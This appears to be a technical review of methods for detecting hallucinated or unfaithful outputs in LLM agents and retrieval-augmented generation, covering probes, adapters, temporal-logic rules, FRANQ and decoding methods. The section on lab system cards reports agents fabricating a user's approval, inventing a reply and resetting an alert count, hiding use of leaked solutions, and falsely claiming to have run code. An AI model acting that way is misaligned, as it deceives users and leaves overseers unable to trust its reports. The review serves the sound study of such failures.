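| Model | Bad calls | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy of approving every call | Bad calls caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 587 of 2,411 | 86% | 76% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,036 of 2,411 | 73% | 57% | 61% |
| Qwen-7B | 333 of 2,000 | 74% | 83% | 62% |

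With Qwen, the probe was less accurate than using no detector. Even these figures may be too high, because the test apparently includes calls that were used to train the probe. The researchers say they set aside a fifth of the data for testing, but they collected 2,411 calls per model and report results on all 2,411 for two of the models.

The paper also tested running the agent three times and checking whether the calls agreed. On GPT-OSS-20B, this caught 79% of the bad calls with no false alarms, while the probe caught 53%. The paper claims better recall for the probe, but it compares the probe's average recall over good and bad calls with the other method's recall on bad calls alone. For the other two models, the published figures imply that the share of bad calls differed between the two methods' tests, so comparing the methods isn't reliable.

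The success of repeated calls suggests that GPT-OSS-20B is uncertain when it makes most of these errors. If it were confident in the wrong call, it would have made the same one each time. The probe could therefore work by detecting uncertainty about which tool to use or which arguments to give it. The experiment doesn't show that the probe compares the call with the user's request.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh used a stricter definition of error in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026). An argument is ungrounded if the user neither stated nor implied it, even if it is plausible or happens to be correct. If a user asks for a flight from Melbourne to Sydney without giving a date, any date in the agent's call is an error. To create many such cases, they had a language model play a user who revealed a request bit by bit, while a hidden list tracked which details the user had given so far. One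 annotator then checked the labels in the test data.

Their detector, the Latent Critic, is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the agent's own model processes text. The original model writes the call, and the adapted version reads the same words alongside it. After the call, the adapted version writes a short verdict, such as "ungrounded: date". With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the AUROCs for ungrounded arguments were:

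| Detector | Unseen tools | Tasks from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.639 | 0.460 |
| Token entropy | 0.674 | 0.485 |
| Linear probe on the original model | 0.782 | 0.616 |
| Separate model of similar size, reading the text | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 |

The top three rows leave out calls to the wrong tool, so they cover a slightly different set of calls. The entropy measures were useless on the second dataset because the model tends to invent the same sensible value each time. The Latent Critic must therefore be detecting something other than uncertainty in the output.

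The detector seems to respond to a tool call needing information that the user hasn't given. The researchers cut calls short at different points and asked for a verdict. The average probability of "ungrounded" was 20% before the call and 16% after the tool's name, then jumped to 95% once the model had written the name of the argument that the user had not supplied. At that point the model had written "date" but no actual date, so the detector can't have compared the value with the conversation.

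That helps catch invented arguments, but it wouldn't catch the swapped order number, because that number was in the record. The labels have the same gap, since their rule checks whether the user has revealed a detail, not whether the agent passed it on correctly. Taken literally, the rule would accept a flight to Perth after the user had asked for Sydney.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh argue that the adapter amplifies a signal that the original model already has, but the evidence is mixed. The linear probe shows that the original hidden states contain some information about missing details, though little of it carries over to new tasks. The adapter also changes the computation and can attend to the whole conversation, so it could be doing the check itself rather than amplifying an existing signal. A separate model trained on the same labels did almost as well. With a second agent, based on Llama,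 the two were nearly tied on the other dataset, at 0.649 and 0.630.

The researchers also copied the adapter's hidden state after an ungrounded call into its processing of a grounded one. Doing this in late layers changed the verdict to "ungrounded" in 96% of cases. They conclude that the detector works independently of the text. But the hidden state probably already contains the verdict by the late layers, so copying it would transfer the verdict however the adapter had reached it.

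When the researchers blocked each call the detector flagged and told the agent which argument it had invented, the share of executed arguments that were correct rose from 49.7% to 69.8%, and the agent still supplied about as many of the required arguments. A generic error message raised the share of correct arguments to a similar level (66.1%), but the share of required arguments the agent supplied fell from 54.8% to 41.9%.

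Neither experiment shows a signal for contradicting the record. One result could reflect uncertainty about the next call, and the other could reflect detection of a missing detail. A direct test would keep the agent's call fixed and change the earlier tool result. The agent would look up order 48127 in both versions, but the earlier search would return 48127 in one and 48172 in the other. A detector that scored the two differently would have to be using the record. Such a detector may be possible, because Ravulapalli and colleagues found that a model's hidden states often still hold the right item when the model names the wrong one from its prompt.

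### Checking with explicit rules

Much of an agent's record is structured, so a program can check some claims without a model. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, describe a language for such rules, based on temporal logic, which expresses the order in which events must happen. One rule might require the agent to search before it answers. Another, which they call grounding, is

for every e in ent(a), e ∈ out(τ)

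Here a is the final answer, τ is the trajectory, ent(a) is the set of names, file paths and numbers in the answer, and out(τ) is the set of those that appear in tool results. An answer passes only if every name, file path and number in it appears in a tool result.

The researchers tested the rule on questions about where 16 public Python projects define particular functions and classes. Three models, which could list folders and read files, produced 1,917 usable trajectories. With an ordinary prompt, the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, answered 49.7% of the questions correctly, but none of those correct answers passed the rule. A benchmark that grades only final answers would count them all as successes. The models' share of correct answers fell from 52% on popular projects to 24% on obscure ones, which suggests they were often answering from memory instead of from the files, though the researchers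 note that popular projects may also differ in size and complexity.

Telling the models to answer only from what they had retrieved raised the number of answers that passed. For the larger models, though, most of the increase came from refusals, which pass automatically because they contain nothing to check.

A language model that judged the same trajectories accepted 6.4% of the answers, while the rule accepted 20.9%. The two agreed on 77.6% of trajectories, compared with about 75% expected by chance at those acceptance rates. These figures imply that both accepted only about 2.5% of the answers, so the rule rejected more than half of those that the judge accepted. Passing the rule was therefore not necessary for the judge to count an answer as supported, although Elkoussy and Perez infer that it was necessary but not sufficient. One likely reason for the rejections is that the rule requires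 exact matches. If one tool result lists a folder and another lists a file inside it, an agent can correctly combine these into a path that no tool returned.

The rule would also pass the refund example. Both 48127 and $240 appear in tool results by the time the agent writes its final message. To catch the error, a program would have to check each call before it runs, against what the record contained at that moment:

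for every value v in call i, v ∈ U ∪ R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rᵢ₋₁

where U is the set of values in the user's messages and Rⱼ is the set in the j-th tool result. At step 2, 48127 appears nowhere in the record, so the program would block the lookup. AgentLTL can express rules about arguments and apply them before a call runs, so a check like this seems feasible.

The rule would still wrongly flag some correct values that don't appear earlier in the record, such as a total the agent calculated or a date it worked out from "tomorrow". More seriously, the rule only checks that a value is present. If the search at step 1 had returned two orders, 48172 for headphones and 48127 for a coffee machine, the agent could refund the wrong one without breaking the rule. To detect that misreading, the checker has to connect the number with the item, which requires something closer to the verifiers that compare claims with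 documents.

### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes several measures of false claims about the record. In one test, another model puts Mythos 5.1 through about 4,100 simulated situations, some with real tools. A judge model then scores its behavior, including "input hallucination" (inventing or misrepresenting the contents of files, tool results or earlier user messages) and false claims to have finished or verified a task. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did better than earlier models on both. The scores, on a scale up to 10, are averaged over all the situations, including many where the error could hardly arise, so they are useful for comparing models but don't show how often the errors occur.

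A second measure does give a rate, the share of training episodes in which a classifier flagged the model's final report as contradicting what it had done. On the training tasks the compared models shared, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% (about one episode in 550) for Mythos 5.1. Other recent models ranged from 0.16% to 0.30%. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. Training tasks also may not resemble what customers ask for.

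While monitoring the model's use inside the company, Anthropic found a case in which the agent needed the user's explicit approval to delete something and supplied a quotation of that approval that the user had never written. In another case, the agent was counting alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that someone had replied with praise, and reset the count. Anthropic places these cases in broader groups of behavior that each make up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A very simple program could catch the invented quotation by searching the user's messages for the quoted words.

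A report can be faithful to the record and still mislead by leaving something out. In another test, Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions were hidden in the working files. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user in 70.1% of cases, apparently out of only the tasks where it found one. Checking the claims in its final message against the record might not reveal the omission.

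OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. The comparison doesn't give a rate for either model, and misaligned behavior covers much more than false reports. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use for misalignment, both inside the company and among customers. Its internal monitors read the full trajectory and depend on the model's written reasoning, where OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information.

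Anthropic has also examined the model's hidden states with a natural language autoencoder, which describes the hidden state at a single token in words. A Claude-based investigator used it to review transcripts that monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new strategy had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The descriptions of its hidden states at those words included "never actually ran it in the session".

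This comes closer than either tool-call experiment to an internal signal that a claim contradicts the record. But it is a single example chosen after the fact, and the descriptions come from a model that may add details. Anthropic doesn't report how often such descriptions appear when the model's report is true, so nobody could calculate an AUROC.

The same review also found cases where the model took a consequential action that the user had not asked for, and its hidden states represented the user as having approved it. A detector that looked for awareness of fabrication might catch the invented test runs, but it would miss the invented approval, because there the model's internal state matches the false claim.

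## How should the two kinds of detector be used together?

The system should respond differently to each detector. If a model has no document and gives a different year for Google's founding each time, it probably lacks the knowledge, so the system should search for a document or decline to answer. If the document gives 2001 and the model answers 1998, the relevant sentence is already in the prompt, so the system should have the model reread the document and rewrite its answer, or warn the user that its answer differs from the document. Another search could make things worse, because it would probably find pages that give 1998, and Xie and colleagues found that models keep their own answer much more often when a passage supports it.

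The detectors also need different access. A verifier can check faithfulness from the text alone, but a measure of uncertainty has to come from the model that wrote the answer. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit with both kinds of detector, leaves uncertainty out of its RAGTruth results for this reason.

### The four combinations

| Signals | Likely situation | Response | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
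| Certain, faithful | The model used a clear statement in the document | Return the answer | Whether the document is right |
| Uncertain, faithful | The document allows several answers, or the uncertainty is a false alarm | Reread the passage and keep the answer if it fits the question | Whether the document settles the question |
| Certain, unfaithful | An override, a consistent misreading or a stock addition | Rewrite from the document, or report both answers | Whether the document or the memory is right |
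| Uncertain, unfaithful | A guess to fill a gap in the document | Search again, or decline | Whether a better document exists |

A certain and faithful answer can still be false, since the models Zhou and colleagues tested were about as certain after reading a false passage as before. Faithfulness scores also depend on how the checker defines "faithful". *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a tool that checks only for contradictions. Answers written without documents scored 0.978, higher than those written with any search method, because there was nothing to contradict.

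Detectors based on uncertainty often raise false alarms on faithful answers. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found in *INTRYGUE* that copying heads make a correct answer more probable but also activate neurons in the last layer that spread the probabilities out again. They therefore multiply the entropy by a score that is low when copying heads are active. On RAGTruth's questions with Llama2-7B, this raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.72, but on news summaries it stayed at 0.60. The correction could also hide misreadings, because the score would also be low when the model copies the wrong date.

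A model's certainty is most misleading when its answer is unfaithful to its documents. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, first had models insert unsupported details into short answers. Perplexity detected these well, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.91. They then let the models make their own errors, giving them only the top search result. In the two worst cases, the AUROC fell to 0.285 and 0.200, so the unsupported answers looked more certain than the supported ones. With two passages, the AUROC rose back to about 0.75.

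Those two low scores are imprecise. The 0.200 is based on only seven supported answers, and some of the "unsupported" answers were refusals that repeated a name from the question. Still, the scores are a good reason to run the faithfulness check even when a model seems certain.

If an answer is both uncertain and unfaithful, the system needs to check whether the document contains the answer. *SURE-RAG* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from detecting hallucinations. The ranking of its method and a GPT-4o judge reversed between a test of evidence sufficiency and a test of hallucination detection, so a good faithfulness detector may be a poor guide to whether another search is needed.

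### FRANQ

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combined the two signals in a method called FRANQ. It estimates the chance that a claim is true:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

Suppose a claim has a 90% chance of being faithful. If it is faithful, it has a 95% chance of being true, and if not, a 40% chance. Then

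P(true) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895

FRANQ uses a small entailment model, AlignScore, to estimate the chance that the claim is faithful to the documents. For long answers, it uses the probability of the claim's tokens, calculated with the documents in the prompt for the faithful case and without them for the unfaithful case. For short answers, it uses semantic entropy for the faithful case and a rough count of the different meanings among sampled answers for the unfaithful case. The main version uses labeled examples to convert each measure into a chance that the claim is true, with separate conversions for faithful and unfaithful claims.

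FRANQ would accept the answer 1998. If the answer has a 5% chance of being faithful to the documents, a 95% chance of being true if it is faithful, and a 98% chance of being true if it isn't, based on the model's memory, then its overall chance of being true is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.98. FRANQ does this by design, since Fadeeva and colleagues don't count a true claim as a hallucination even if the documents don't support it. Where the document is the authority, as with a company's policies, the system should report P(faithful) separately instead of including it in the sum.

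The best evidence for using two measures comes from Llama 3B's long answers. AlignScore predicted whether a claim was faithful with an AUROC of 0.856. The probability the model gave a claim without the documents scored only 0.273, because claims with a high probability tended to be unfaithful. Among unfaithful claims, though, this probability was the best predictor of which were false (0.667), while AlignScore did no better than chance (0.477).

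The researchers tested FRANQ on long answers to 76 questions, 44 of them from RAGTruth, and on short answers to 1,000 questions from each of four sets. These are the AUPRCs for detecting false claims, where a higher score is better:

| Test | Llama 3B | Falcon 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, FRANQ | 0.140 | 0.173 | 0.081 | 0.090 |
| Long answers, best other method | 0.124 | 0.162 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
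| Short answers, FRANQ | 0.631 | 0.711 | 0.647 | 0.496 |
| Short answers, best other method | 0.629 | 0.705 | 0.640 | 0.474 |

The Gemma model had 4 billion parameters in the long test and 12 billion in the short one. FRANQ's lead on short answers is consistent but mostly tiny. The table slightly understates FRANQ's practical advantage, because the "best other method" changes from column to column and someone choosing a method in advance wouldn't know which to pick.

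The results on long answers are too noisy to rank the methods. Only about 6% of the claims are false, so guessing would score about 0.06. The Llama 8B test has only roughly 25 false claims. A version of FRANQ with a different calibration scored 0.150 on Gemma but 0.043 on Llama 8B.

The long answers are also unusual because the prompt told the models to take half their claims from the passages and half from their own knowledge. This is why more than half of the claims are unfaithful. Fewer than 5% contradict the passages, and the researchers grouped those with unsupported additions, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about overrides.

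Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, take a similar approach but assess truth instead of faithfulness. Their system, SABER, estimates whether the model's answer from memory and its answer from the document would each be right. It then uses the one more likely to be right, or abstains if neither reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces errors but makes the system abstain more often.

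With Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset with many conflicts, SABER answered 80.2% of questions correctly when it never abstained, compared with 69.4% for always using the document and 23.5% for always using memory. On Natural Questions, it answered 52.1% correctly, compared with 61.2% for a fine-tuned model. The researchers trained and tested SABER on questions from the same five collections, so it may partly have learned how often each collection's documents are wrong.

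### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are unfaithful. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900 gives 80 true alarms and 90 false ones. More than half of the alarms are false, although the detector is fairly good. Asking the model to reread the document does little harm when an alarm is false, but blocking every flagged answer would withhold 90 faithful ones.

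It is tempting to reduce false alarms by requiring both detectors to agree. Suppose an uncertainty detector catches 60% of the unfaithful answers and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, and that the two detectors' errors are independent:

| Rule | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness detector alone | 80 | 90 |
| Both detectors | 48 | 18 |
| Either detector | 92 | 252 |

If an alarm requires both detectors to flag an answer, most alarms will be correct, but the system would miss answers in which the model confidently contradicts its documents. Catching those answers is the main reason to have a faithfulness detector. It seems better to act whenever the faithfulness detector flags an answer, and to use the model's uncertainty to choose which action to take.

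Raising the threshold also helps less than test results suggest. Ansari and Agrahari found thresholds at which at least 95% of perplexity's alarms were correct, and at these thresholds it typically caught about 37% of the unsupported answers. If half of their test answers were unsupported, as their matching procedure suggests, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the supported ones. At the same rates, 1,000 answers of which 100 were unsupported would produce about 37 true alarms and 17 false ones, so only about two thirds of the alarms would be correct.

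Rewriting can also let errors through. If the system rewrites the 80 answers it caught and half are still unfaithful, the same detector would miss about 8 of those 40. A system that keeps rewriting until its detector flags nothing will therefore tend to end up with errors that the detector misses, so a different detector should check the rewritten answers.

### Pushing the model towards its document

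A system can also change how the model selects its words. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model with and without the document and exaggerates the difference. If a token's logit is L with the document and L₀ without it, the new logit is

L′ = (1 + α) L − α L₀

where α sets the strength. Suppose that 1998 leads 2001 by 5 without the document and by 1 with it, so the model would still answer 1998 with a probability of 73%. With α at 0.5, the new lead is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1, and the probability of 1998 falls to 27%.

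But if the document only reduces the lead from 5 to 4.8, the new lead is 1.5 × 4.8 − 0.5 × 5 = 4.7, and 1998 still has a probability of 99%. The method amplifies whatever influence the document already has, so it does little to correct the strongest overrides.

Context-Fidelity Boosting, the more recent method from Zhang and colleagues, adds a bonus to the logits of the document's tokens. The bonus is fixed in the simplest version. A second version makes it larger when the document changes the model's prediction more, and a third also favors tokens that seem more relevant.

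The bonus raises 2001 but doesn't lower 1998, which may explain the method's poor results on altered passages. With Llama3-8B, its best version was right on 35% of these, compared with 58% for context-aware decoding and 87% for AdaCAD, a variant of context-aware decoding that sets α from the divergence between the two predictions. The bonus did better on one-sentence news summaries, scoring 67 on a measure of factual consistency, against 46 for context-aware decoding. It therefore looks more useful against unsupported additions than against overrides. It would also work poorly on misreadings, because a fixed bonus raises the right and wrong dates equally if both are in the document.

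### When the document is false

All of these methods also make a model more likely to repeat false claims from a document. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, measured this by asking the same questions with true and with false facts in the prompt. Across 267 cases in which Llama-3.1-8B knew the right answer but the prompt contained a false one, the model answered wrongly 19.9% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 47.9% with context-aware decoding, and 69.7% with AdaCAD. It was right 11% to 13% of the time with all three, so the two decoding methods mainly turned refusals into wrong answers. But when the facts were true, AdaCAD did better than any other method they tested.

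AdaCAD gives the document more weight when the document changes the model's prediction more, but a large change shows only that the document and the model's memory disagree. When the facts in the prompt were false, AdaCAD's average weight was 0.375 if the model had learned the right answer and 0.367 if it hadn't.

Strict instructions can stop a model from giving correct answers even when every passage is true. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but irrelevant passages and told it to answer only from its context. The model declined to answer any of the 147 questions, although it knew many of the answers. Declining is right for questions about a company's policies, but not for questions of general knowledge.

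If the aim is a true answer, choosing between the document and the model's memory requires an estimate of how reliable each is. Suppose that 95% of documents are right, that the model's memory is right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Only the document is right in 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of cases, and only the memory is right in 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the document 83% of the time. But if the subject is so familiar that memory is right 99% of the time, that figure falls to 16%. When a faithfulness detector raises an alarm, the model's uncertainty without the document can therefore help decide which source to trust. If the model is unsure, the document is more likely to be right. If the model is confident, that is weaker evidence for its memory than it seems, because models can also be confidently wrong.

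Pham and Tran built a system along these lines. The model first writes down what it knows, six times, and a small trained network judges how reliable each statement is. A second trained component gives each possible answer a probability P, and the operator supplies π, the share of documents expected to be right. For answers taken from the document, the system adjusts P:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit 0.25

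Here logit p means ln(p/(1 − p)), and 0.25 is the share of fully correct contexts in the training data. For an answer with a P of 0.4, the adjusted probability is 0.95 if π is 0.9 and 0.18 if π is 0.1. The system gives the most probable answer if its adjusted probability is above one half, and otherwise abstains.

On the paper's own questions, the system scored 35.0 points with Llama, measured as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, compared with 27.5 for the best other method. Its probabilities were less reliable on the questions in *ClashEval*, where they averaged 0.49 for answers that were right 18% of the time. The larger model tested mostly couldn't answer questions about housing law from memory, and on those questions the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for simply reading the document.
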